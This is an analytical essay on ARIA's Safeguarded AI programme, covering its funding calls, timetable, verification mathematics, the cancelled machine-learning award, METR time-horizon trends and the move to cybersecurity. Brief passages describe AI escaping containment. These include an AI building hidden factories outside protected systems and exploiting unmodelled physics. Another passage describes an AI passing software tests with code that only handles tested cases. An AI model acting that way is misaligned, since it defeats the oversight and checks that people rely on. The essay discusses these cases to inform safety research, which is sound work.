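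| Design | At least 1,000 different keys must be possible, and the lock-pickers see the design in advance |
| Disputes | The team that runs LessWrong decides |

If the charity outcome is ignored, Goldhaber breaks even at a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. The first deadline falls at the end of December 2026.

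If Goldhaber loses, it will be weak evidence that such a proof is impossible, since Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries. It would be stronger evidence that few people have found a physical guarantee worth the effort, even for something as simple as a lock. The definition of picking is also unsettled. One commenter asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count. The bettors left such questions to the arbiter, so even this small problem needs human judgement about whether the proof covers the right thing.

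### What the choice of domains concedes

In the first thesis, Dalrymple set seven criteria for early applications, which show how far he accepted these objections.

| Criterion | What Dalrymple looked for |
|---|---|
| Scalable | Versions of the problem that range from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today |
| Known in principle | A solid scientific consensus on how the system works, and sufficiently detailed measurements |
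| Predictable in principle | Behaviour that small differences at the start do not swamp |
| High need for trust | Users who hold back from AI because it is unreliable |
| Free of bias, or with a plan to reduce it | Data and models that will not build in unfair patterns |
| Relevant on a large scale | Possible benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| Existing baseline | Present-day methods for comparison |

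The requirement for known science excludes most of Dickson's examples, including new viruses and misinformation, and the requirement for predictability excludes chaos. The existing baseline makes a claim of success testable, because an operator can compare a new controller with the old one even if the proof rests on a poor model. Dalrymple and his critics therefore disagreed less about early applications than the titles of their work suggest.

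Dalrymple did not apply the criteria strictly. Besides power grids and telecommunications networks, his list of areas to explore included weather prediction, the standard example of a system sensitive to small differences in its starting conditions, and the planning of research and development, which depends heavily on discoveries nobody has made yet. The criteria also applied only to early demonstrations. He still wanted to show that the gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI.

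Ammann was more explicit about the limit, saying that the approach targets AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone. A more capable AI might act in ways that the model's physics does not include. A commenter who works on the approach called the word "guaranteed" a misnomer, because he regards the method as one layer of protection among several.

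Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the urgent danger from advanced AI to argue that it is important, though he acknowledged that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann replies to this kind of criticism that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protect power, water and transport from attack. That is plausible and doesn't require a model of the whole world, but a guarantee for the power grid wouldn't cover anything outside it. A commenter on Dickson's post described an AI that builds its own factories in a hidden place, outside every protected system. Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge" and said that his own long-term designs would require all AIs to operate within a single proven infrastructure.

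## The planned order of work and what funded teams have delivered

Hatfield-Dodds had said he would love to see a demonstration, and Dalrymple planned to have one by the end of 2027. The demonstration required a common language for world models, specifications and proofs; a platform built on that language; AI adapted to use it; and products made with the result. ARIA opened six funding calls for this work in just over fourteen months.

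| Call | Opened | Sum | Teams expected | What the teams were to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 11 April 2024 | £3.5 million | 10–16 | Define the modelling, specification and proof languages |
| Applications, exploratory phase | 7 August 2024 | £5.4 million | About 10 | Study users' needs, find data and write test problems |
| Social integration | 15 October 2024 | £3.4 million | 2–6 | Work out how society could set acceptable risks and govern the technology |
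| Software and interfaces | 11 February 2025 | £14.2 million | 3–6 | Build the platform and the tools through which people use it |
| Machine learning, proposal phase | 2 April 2025 | £1 million | Up to 5 | Write full proposals for the main award |
| Machine learning, main award | 25 June 2025 | £18 million | 1 | Adapt frontier AI to the method |

Dalrymple planned further rounds for three of these groups. He expected to spend about £1.9 million on a second phase of theory and £1 million on studies of how the finished systems affect society. He planned either £8.2 million or £8.4 million for applications, giving both figures in the same call. These rounds brought planned spending to almost £57 million of the £59 million budget. He would have to take money from one of the groups to pay for anything large he hadn't foreseen.

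### Small awards before large ones

Theory came first because, as Dalrymple wrote in the theory call, most of the programme depended on whether the theory made progress. Each team chose a problem that the language would plausibly need solved, and wasn't asked to plan the whole language. Teams set success criteria precise enough that they could in principle be written in Lean. A team could switch problems if its original one turned out to be misconceived or too hard.

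Mathematicians who build models work in separate groups and often don't know one another's concepts, which was part of the difficulty. Dalrymple therefore planned to have the funded teams rate how well the others collaborated in a confidential survey twice a year. In the second phase, a single lead author would turn the results into one definition.

In applications and machine learning, Dalrymple paid for exploration before committing larger sums. About ten application teams would share £5.4 million, and ARIA would then put roughly £2 million to £4 million into each of the two to four areas it kept. In machine learning, up to five teams would get about £200,000 each to prepare for an award of £18 million. Dalrymple wanted to give more teams time to think a proposal through and to reduce the risk of making such a large award. He kept the option of choosing nobody. Applicants for the main award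 also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if they won.

The plan for software changed. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple intended to pay one or two organisations to draw up requirements for the platform, and to make a much larger award if that went well. By February 2025 he had merged the two steps, so ARIA would choose teams for the whole job and could stop them after twelve months. This gave ARIA much the same protection without a second competition, which would have taken months that the timetable did not allow.

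The order of the calls changed too. Dalrymple moved applications up from last place to second, although the call he had promised for May 2024 didn't come out until August. He had planned the machine-learning call third, ahead of the software call, but it came last, almost a year after the theory call. This delay probably mattered more, because the software developers needed to know what the machine-learning researchers wanted from the platform.

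### Three or four months to put everything together

Dalrymple gave applicants for the machine-learning funding a timetable for the rest of the programme and repeated it unchanged in June 2025. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award that November, which disrupted most of the timetable.

| Planned date | Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the requirements for software and interfaces | Impossible as planned, because ARIA never chose the organisation |
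| July 2026 | ARIA cuts the application areas to between two and four | Dropped, along with the second applications round |
| September 2026 | Theory teams hand over a full specification of the languages | Still an aim in May 2026 |
| August–September 2027 | Developers finish the software and interfaces, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance | Still ahead, but without that organisation |
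| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilots | Replaced by cybersecurity projects |

The critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, ran from theory through software to products. The theory teams had until September 2026, almost two and a half years after the call, to complete the language. Developers would then have eleven or twelve months to finish implementing it, leaving application teams three or four months with the finished software before the final demonstration. If the language had arrived four months late and everything else had gone to plan, the software would have been ready only as the programme ended.

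Teams could have done some of this work in parallel. The application teams chosen in July 2026 would have had about 17 months in total, and Dalrymple expected them to start with prototypes of the tools. His revised thesis listed as an unanswered question how each group could start soonest, for example by using "a preliminary version of each dependency". Prototypes would have let the teams learn and build, but a safety certificate is valid only for the exact model it refers to, so a late change to the language could have forced a team to redo its proofs just before the demonstration.

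The earlier dates were tight as well. The machine-learning organisation, possibly a new non-profit, would begin work in early 2026 and have to approve the software requirements by May. ARIA's twelve-month review of the developers would fall around June, three months before the theory teams finished the language that the developers had to implement. ARIA could then judge how well the developers had collected requirements, but it could hardly judge their software. In 2024 Dalrymple expected to choose the application areas in early 2026, around the time the exploratory funding ran out in March, but by mid-2025 that choice had slipped to July.

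This leaves very little margin for a project that begins with unsolved mathematics. Dalrymple could have reduced the risk to the demonstration by starting with an existing modelling language suited to one application, such as a power grid, and generalising later. He wanted a single framework for grids, epidemics and supply chains, and Ammann still argues that choosing any one existing language would limit what the tools could eventually do. That is a reasonable choice for research meant to be useful in the 2030s, but it made a convincing demonstration in 2027 less likely.

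### A common language for chance and choice

On 25 October 2024, ARIA (2024) announced 22 theory teams, more than it had expected to choose, including people from institutions in Tallinn, Pisa and Berkeley. If the teams shared the planned £3.5 million, each received about £160,000 on average. Many of them use category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and fit together. The funding also prompted Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, to open a UK office, and led to the creation of GLAIVE, a non-profit research institute in Glasgow.

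Dalrymple's model for the result was the relational database. In 1970 Edgar Codd proposed a general way to organise data as tables. His idea led to the query language SQL, which let programmers query very different databases in much the same way. Dalrymple hoped for a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge. Ammann kept the comparison in her 2026 thesis, but she expects AI agents to be the heaviest users.

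A problem from the programme's early planning shows why this needs new mathematics. World models have to combine chance events, such as the weather, with choices that nobody can assign a probability to, such as a trader's. Suppose a fair coin decides whether tomorrow is windy, a trader bets on wind or calm, and somebody is harmed if the trader guesses correctly. The risk of harm is 50% whichever bet the trader makes before the coin lands, but it could be anything from 0% to 100% if the trader sees the result first.

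The order of two coin tosses makes no difference when nobody has to make a choice, and programmers who write probabilistic models rely on this to rearrange their code. They can't do so as freely when a model includes choices, because a seemingly harmless change of order can change what somebody knew when they chose. At a workshop in December 2023, before the programme began, mathematicians asked whether giving each source of uncertainty its own name could restore this freedom.

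The theory teams' shared definition, which was due in September 2026, has to settle questions like this one. In May, Ammann still described it as something the programme aimed to deliver, along with a library of results about combining models. ARIA's list of theory projects still had the definition as an "intended output" after August, but that wording could easily be left over from 2024, so it doesn't show whether the teams met the deadline.

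In the same list, ARIA marks 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed. Closure is poor evidence of failure, since ARIA originally committed money only until September 2025. GLAIVE's project is one of the closed ones, so ARIA helped to fund the start of an institute and then stopped funding the work, at least under that project.

### Proofs that fit together

Participants at the 2023 workshop also asked whether they could build a safety proof for a whole system from safety proofs for its parts. This matters a lot for a power grid, because searching for one certificate that covers thousands of generators and controllers at once would probably be hopeless.

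Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two mathematicians whom ARIA funds, have since written about a version of this problem in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which came out in April 2026. Ammann included it in the reading list for her thesis a month later. Capucci leads a theory project on specification languages and Myers leads one on how systems combine, both among the 15 active projects.

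A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that is zero when a system is at rest, positive otherwise, and always falling until the system comes to rest. Engineers who find one know that the system will settle, without simulating it. Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving that each part of a system behaves well as long as its neighbours stay within stated limits, and then checking that these limits are compatible.

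A small example shows why the last step matters. Let x and y be the voltage errors in two neighbouring parts of a grid, and suppose they change as follows:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

The positive numbers a and b measure how strongly each part disturbs the other. If the parts were not connected, both errors would die away, so the size of x is a Lyapunov function for one part and the size of y is a Lyapunov function for the other. Now connect them, with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. Engineers can combine the two functions into V = |x| + 0.6|y|, which changes at a rate of at most

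−|x| + 0.5|y| + 0.6(−|y| + 1.5|x|) = −0.1|x| − 0.1|y|

This is negative unless both errors are zero, so the connected grid settles too. A suitable weighting exists whenever a × b is less than 1. If b rises to 3, the product is 1.5 and the errors can grow without limit, even though each part is still stable by itself.

Control engineers have long used such conditions for particular kinds of system. The programme needs rules that work for many kinds at once and that a computer can apply. With these rules, a grid operator could replace one generator and recheck only the proofs for that generator and its connections. The paper is a good sign for the theory area because its subject is close to a question the programme's mathematicians asked at the start. The work is still several steps away from a tool that an operator could use to combine proofs.

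Mirco Giacobbe, at the University of Birmingham, leads another active project, on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a formal way of stating requirements about the order and timing of events. The danger score for the hospital battery could show only that something bad was unlikely to happen. Operators may also need to know that something good will happen eventually, such as a battery recovering to 11 MWh after dropping to 5 MWh.

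A suitable score for this is the missing charge in MWh divided by 0.6, which starts at 10. If the chance of a fall is at most 20%, the charge rises by at least 0.6 MWh on average in each half-hour, so the score drops by at least 1 on average. Since the score cannot go below zero, the battery must eventually recover, and it takes at most ten half-hours, or five hours, on average.

Ammann's reading list also includes *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which Giacobbe wrote with three colleagues. The paper appeared in the same month that ARIA announced the theory awards, so it is very unlikely to be a result of the funding, but it helps explain why ARIA would want to fund Giacobbe.

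### Software for people, then for AI agents

In the software call, Dalrymple described a platform for world models and specifications, similar to the version-control systems programmers use to record and merge one another's changes. People and AI assistants would edit the models together. The platform would check proofs in at least six existing formats and any new ones the theory teams devised. ARIA would judge the interface developers' work by reviews from the programme's other teams.

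By May 2026, close to a year after the contracts were due to start, Ammann now saw AI agents as the platform's main users. She wanted large numbers of them to work in parallel while a small group of people steered and audited them. Each agent would have its own copy of the database and merge its changes later. The platform would store models and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so if two agents made incompatible changes, it could identify the rule they had broken. An ordinary version-control system would only highlight the lines that differed.

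She also wanted the database to accept certain changes only with a valid proof. Suppose an agent edits the model of the hospital battery so that the charge can rise or fall by 2 MWh in each half-hour, instead of 1 MWh. The old certificate would no longer work. Starting from 11 MWh, a new one of the same form would limit the risk only to 1 in 128, even before the correction for a full battery. The specification requires less than 1 in 10,000, so the database would reject the edit. When accepting an edit, the database would check only what the change affected, which matters when thousands of agents are saving work at the same time.

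Ammann presented these features as her current thinking about what the platform should do. This is close to Dalrymple's schedule, which had the developers spend their first year on requirements. But during that year the requirements shifted towards AI agents, and the machine-learning organisation that was supposed to approve them did not exist. ARIA told the tooling teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same, but it also promised a larger and more ambitious toolkit. The extra money can pay for more developers, but it may do little to speed up the language definition they depend on.

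CatColab, an online environment from Topos Institute in which people build formal models together, is the closest thing to a working tool in Ammann's reading list. ARIA funds Topos's UK branch for theory, but the list includes plenty of work that ARIA had no part in, so CatColab's inclusion is weak evidence that the programme paid for it. It is also a tool for conceptual modelling, which is only one of the jobs that Ammann's platform has to do. CatColab is an encouraging example of the programme's mathematics in use, but it provides little evidence of delivery by the teams sharing the £14.2 million.

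Somebody will also have to maintain the software. Dalrymple had given that job to the machine-learning organisation, which would have had its own board, outside funding and a reason to keep the code working after 2027. Ammann lists how to maintain the open-source tools, including their documentation, standards and governance, among her unanswered questions. This may be one of the more serious losses from the cancellation, because a toolkit for the 2030s is of little use if nobody fixes it after ARIA's contracts end.

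The new plans seem to exceed the £59 million that ARIA still gives as the programme's budget. If ARIA added the whole £18 million to the tooling rounds that Dalrymple had planned, tooling would receive £42 million. The exploratory applications phase, the machine-learning proposals and the £22 million for cybersecurity would bring the total to about £70 million. ARIA has either cut some of the planned rounds or found money elsewhere.

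### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The six social-integration teams, the most Dalrymple had allowed for, were to start in March 2025 and work for up to 18 months. He wanted them to influence the design of the tools while it was still easy to change. He said he would accept mathematical theories, algorithms, decision-making procedures that an organisation could write into its rules, or philosophical and strategic insights.

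One of Dalrymple's examples would improve the specification in the battery case. That specification limits the chance that at least one person comes to harm, so it treats an accident that kills one patient the same as one that kills a hundred. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation often instead use a curve that gives the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. A community might accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an accident kills at least one person, but only 1 in 10 million that one kills at least a hundred. Dalrymple wanted teams to adapt these curves to AI and to find fair ways of drawing them when the people affected disagree.

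Several projects that ARIA lists deal with that disagreement. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine people's conflicting preferences about safety into one decision. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about AI specifications. The two approaches could well give different answers, because Brill's takes preferences as they are, while Ovadya's gives people a chance to change their minds first.

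Pascal Berrang and Giacobbe at Birmingham, with Yang Zhang at the CISPA research centre, work on verifying an AI system's safety without revealing private information. A company may want a regulator to trust its proof without having to disclose the details of its product. Ammann still lists this kind of checking as an open problem.

Cullen O'Keefe, at the Institute for Law & AI, leads a project on AI that follows the law, and Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute lead one on better formal models of society. Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations studies how to govern organisations that develop advanced AI. Dalrymple had wanted researchers in this area to look for weaknesses in the machine-learning organisation's governance. That organisation could have adopted their proposals at once, but after the cancellation the researchers had to find another organisation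 to persuade.

Dalrymple's test for all six projects was whether they influenced how people build and use the programme's systems, during and after the programme. The developers are not due to finish the platform until 2027, so the teams could hardly have passed that test within their 18 months. The planned £1 million of follow-up studies needed systems that were beginning to take shape, and Dalrymple expected to open the call for them around late 2026. In the autumn of 2026, ARIA's only open call under the programme was for cybersecurity.

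### What the application teams were asked to find out

In the exploratory applications phase, product developers would study a field, find data and draft models by hand, while organisations that might eventually use the products would explain their needs and current methods. Dalrymple asked the developers to prepare a series of test problems in each field, from simple to very hard, which he wanted to use as benchmarks for the whole programme.

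Dalrymple ruled out verified software as a field for demonstrations, although he thought it suited the method very well. He argued that AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, so success there would do little to change anyone's mind. He preferred systems that combine software with physical processes. ARIA has since moved its applications money to cybersecurity, where most of the work is verifying software, so it now funds the kind of demonstration he had ruled out.

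The best-documented result from this phase concerns the supply of medicines. SAILS, a project led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains. The team built a library and mathematical models of how these chains operate, and identified the uses of Safeguarded AI that looked most promising. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

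This is what Dalrymple had asked for at this stage, and 80 interviews is a serious effort to find out what users want. The work does not yet test his central claim about applications, that a system with guarantees could beat existing methods and that an organisation would run it. A model of a supply chain can be accurate and useful even if no one can prove much about an AI that manages it. The second round was supposed to test the claim, with two to four teams working full-time on deployable products.

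With that round cancelled, the exploratory projects were due to end in March 2026, although ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The teams' models and industry contacts may still be useful if ARIA returns to physical systems. Ammann has asked whether progress in AI might justify another call for applications in 2027. A team that started then would have less than a year before the programme ends, compared with the 17 months in Dalrymple's timetable.

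Dalrymple had planned to use the test problems, among other things, to compare the machine-learning area's AI controllers with existing methods. ARIA cancelled the work that was supposed to produce those controllers before the application teams reached the end of their original funding, so the test problems can no longer be used for that comparison.

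## Why ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award

ARIA had expected one UK non-profit to build the controllers for those test problems from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The £18 million award and the £3.6 million that other funders had to promise would have given it at least £21.6 million, or £900,000 a month.

That is far too little to build a frontier model, so the organisation would have had to retrain copies of an existing one for the jobs in the gatekeeper method, from writing world models to training controllers. Dalrymple told applicants to work on these jobs together because each depended on the others.

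Applicants could start a new non-profit. An AI company, an infrastructure company or a university could also set one up, as long as the non-profit had its own board and legal structure. Dalrymple barred for-profit companies and universities from running the work themselves because he did not expect them to meet his standards for governance and security. The makers of the most capable models mostly kept the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) private, so an independent team would have needed a company's help to retrain one, or would have had to use a weaker open model.

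### Why Dalrymple wanted secrecy and an independent board

Dalrymple expected that the research, if it succeeded, would reduce accidents but also make misuse easier. For example, an AI that can find a way to run the hospital battery and prove that it keeps patients safe needs only a different specification to find a reliable way to cut off the hospital's power.

The organisation therefore had to work in a secure environment and prevent leaks of model weights and even concrete ideas for algorithms. In its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), ARIA expected the organisation to protect most patentable inventions as trade secrets. By June 2025 Dalrymple had softened this expectation and let applicants propose their own intellectual property policy.

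The board's sole mission would be to ensure that the organisation developed and released its technology in the service of humanity. Applicants had to explain how they would stop future profits from compromising that mission, make non-profit status as hard as possible to change, and keep inventions from passing to a spin-off company. They also had to say how they would pay for computing power without giving its suppliers too much influence.

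Dalrymple gave the organisational requirements a lot of weight. A full application could run to 50 pages, with up to 40 on the organisation and only up to 10 on the technical plan. Few groups could offer world-class machine learning, strong security, a suitable legal structure and £3.6 million in pledges from other funders.

### How ARIA reached the decision

By late June 2025, ARIA had funded what Dalrymple called "a handful of teams" to write full proposals. ARIA's cancellation notice doesn't identify the teams or their ideas, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Dalrymple lost interest because AI models had become so good or because the bids looked weak. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have no right to see the proposals either.

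The public explanation comes from the interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Dalrymple said that over the previous 12 months every frontier model had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to a trend across the last four or five models rather than to a single release.

Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would "more likely than not" select no winner. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, because he now expected many of the capabilities it would develop "to come online soon by default". He had not thought of stopping early until the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Gur, the chief executive, when they called him.

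Dalrymple said this conversation happened "so close to applications closing", which suggests September 2025, since the deadline was 1 October. He did not say when the applicants were told or how they reacted.

ARIA would have lost little by waiting for the bids. The first-phase teams had already done most of the work it was paying for, and under its timetable every applicant was due an answer by 17 November, eleven days before the interview appeared. Dalrymple had also asked applicants to address the question on which he cancelled the competition. He wanted them to measure what ready-made AI tools could already do, and then predict how much of any improvement over the two years would come from their own work and how much from general progress in AI. Each first-phase team could have at least two 90-minute meetings with him and Bengio, so he probably had a fair idea of their plans. But the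 competition was open to other applicants too, and he decided before anyone had to submit a final answer.

The decision to stop at once can reasonably be defended. If he was going to reject everyone, deciding quickly let the applicants' prospective staff and funders move on to something else and freed ARIA's money two or three months earlier. The thinking about governance could still have been useful, because ARIA had told the first-phase applicants that they could publish their answers.

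### What METR's time horizon measures

The graph in ARIA's interview shows METR's time horizon, a measure from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

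P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and says nothing about how long the AI spends on them. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for anything that controls a power grid. If b is 1, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person three minutes.

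For an AI that searches for proofs, the standard is much more useful. The checker rejects every failed attempt, so the AI can try again. If attempts are independent and each has an even chance of success, ten in a row will all fail only about once in a thousand times. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that misses the key idea once may keep missing it. Even so, a rising time horizon is good evidence about proof search, which Dalrymple had designed to tolerate failure, but much weaker evidence about a controller's reliability.

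The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that frontier horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. OpenAI released o3 two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the old rate, the horizon would have grown to about an hour in that time, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives o3 about 110 minutes. Dalrymple could therefore see a clear acceleration before he cancelled the award.

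Later models supported his view. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same week as ARIA's interview, as 4 hours and 50 minutes. The seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have put it at about two hours.

METR has kept revising the measure because models were becoming too capable for its tasks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. After adding new tasks, METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with its previous estimate of 109 days. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.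 Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The rate of growth is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would affect the trend itself.

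### How much could change during the award

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) over the award's 24 months. The table applies this formula to a model with a five-hour horizon at the start of 2026, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, the trend since 2019 | About 11-fold | 54 hours, just over a working week |
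| 3.6 months, METR's estimate in November 2026 | About 100-fold | 500 hours, about three working months |
| 89 days, METR's estimate in January 2026 | About 300-fold | 1,500 hours, about nine working months |

An organisation could expect to use much the same kind of AI throughout the award under the slower trend, but under either of the faster ones it would have to plan for models completely unlike those it started with.

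The faster rates may not last until the end of 2027. A post called *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress. Starting from a five-hour horizon in November 2025, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give about 50 hours by November 2026, and a doubling time of seven months would give about 16. METR's 27 hours is between the two, although its harder tasks make the comparison rough.

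### When to stop funding what companies will build anyway

A public funder should drop a project if companies will supply the same thing at about the same time, their version is good enough, and the money can do more elsewhere. The amount it has already spent should not affect the decision.

Whether the award was worthwhile could depend on timing alone. Suppose the machine-learning area needed models with a horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, which is 16 times the starting point. Companies would have to double the horizon four times to get there. If each doubling took seven months, they would need 28 months and finish four months after the award ended. If each took 3.6 months, they would finish after about 14 months, with ten months of the new organisation's funding left.

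A specially trained model also loses its advantage sooner when ordinary models improve quickly. If retraining made a model's horizon four times longer, ordinary models would catch up in 14 months at the slower rate and in about seven at the faster one. The organisation would have needed some of those seven months to finish the retraining and test the result.

The organisation could have responded to faster progress by retraining each new model as it came out. Dalrymple had asked applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own work, so he knew that better models would help the organisation as well as compete with it. Faster progress therefore justified cancelling only if retraining would have added little to each new model. Dalrymple evidently believed this, but in the interview he offered no comparison between retrained and ordinary models, which would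 have been much better evidence for his decision than METR's graph.

He was probably right about programming and formal proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model for writing formal proofs in April 2025, the same month ARIA opened the first phase of the competition. In the second thesis, Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, work that would have taken the toolkit's developers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The result came out in April 2026, about three months after the award would have begun. One success doesn't establish what length of task models can reliably complete, but it shows how soon the organisation would have had to compete with general models on work of this length.

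A computer can check a proof, but deciding whether a world model of a hospital or a power grid leaves out something important takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update also included tasks that need judgement. AI models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like modelling a grid, but all three lack an automatic check, and companies find it harder to train AI on tasks where success can't be checked quickly.

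Records of how AI companies use their own models suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability and compared them with internal data on real work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

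In the example of the 80-hour horizon, an 18-month delay would move the arrival date from 14 months into the award to 32 months, well after the award was due to end. Whether companies would make the organisation redundant therefore depends heavily on how closely its work resembled METR's tasks. Searching for certificates resembles them closely, but agreeing on a world model with engineers who have incomplete measurements does not.

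ARIA could have considered a smaller award for world modelling alone. Dalrymple had reason to resist splitting the work, since he thought its parts depended on one another, and a new non-profit had no obvious advantage over AI companies in teaching models better judgement. But by late 2025, world modelling was the part of the plan he had least reason to expect would be solved by default.

### What companies may not supply

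Even with a general model that writes good code, a grid operator who wants a verified controller needs someone to train it, find a certificate for it and add a backup that can take over safely. AI companies have little reason to do this for one country's grid or hospitals while they can sell general assistants worldwide. But a capable coding model could let a small group of engineers do much of this work if they had a suitable modelling language and checker. On this point, the cancellation is easiest to defend if ARIA delivers those tools in time.

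Secure handling is harder to replace. Dalrymple had imagined a facility where dangerous AI stayed contained and only narrower, verified products came out. Companies protect their weights for commercial reasons, but they also sell access to their models, which he wanted to avoid with AI too dangerous to use directly. ARIA later wrote that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This weakens the case for paying for the facility, but only because the danger it was meant to contain has already spread. If anyone can obtain similar capabilities elsewhere, one secure organisation in Britain can do less to prevent misuse.

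Progress at AI companies would not produce the independent board. ARIA had excluded companies because it wanted people without a profit motive to decide what to release and to whom. Without the organisation, the programme has to rely on models whose owners can change the price, restrict access or alter how the models behave. In the second thesis, Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, since how much the programme can get from AI depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are. A small non-profit could not have guaranteed this, but it would have given ARIA a team that could study and adapt a model from the inside.

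Ammann wrote that moving the £18 million to the tooling area would speed up delivery of the tools, and that the area was fully funded by May 2026. She did not break the sum down by project. The move follows from Dalrymple's forecast. As general models improve, a specially trained model becomes less valuable, but a good proof checker becomes more valuable because there is more AI-written work to check.

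Dalrymple also hoped the tools would influence what companies supply. He said in the interview that frontier AI companies were eager for difficult new training tasks, and that ARIA's open-source tools could provide them. An AI can sometimes pass software tests by writing code that works only for the cases tested, but a proof checker would be much harder to fool because a proof has to cover every case. Companies might then pay for much of the training that ARIA had planned to fund, and their next models would be better at using ARIA's tools.

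This is a cheap way to get the skills, but it gives up the control that Dalrymple originally demanded. Companies would train the AI, and ARIA would have no say in who used it or which specifications they gave it.

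## The move to cybersecurity and eight-week work cycles

AI agents already write software much faster than anyone can check it. In the second thesis, Ammann expected this gap to harm society in two ways, through security failures and through useful AI systems that organisations did not trust enough to adopt.

Her solution is to require AI agents to supply proofs with their code. The tooling area builds software for this, while the applications area tries AI's existing verification abilities on important systems, starting with security-critical software.

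### Why software came first

In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple gave two reasons for the new direction besides shorter AI timelines, which meant the programme had to make a difference sooner. The first was that "feedback loops in information technology are much faster". The second was that he wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems as those systems took on longer research projects.

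Cybersecurity gives researchers faster feedback than power-grid control does. A team that has verified a piece of network software can hand it to attackers the same day and learn within a week whether they can break in. A team with a new grid controller would need months of simulation, and then an operator willing to let the controller run part of a real grid. Although a successful attack reveals a flaw, a failed one shows only that these attackers didn't find one in time.

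Dalrymple's first idea was a formally verified firewall. Some connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires but now cross the open internet, where more people can attack them.

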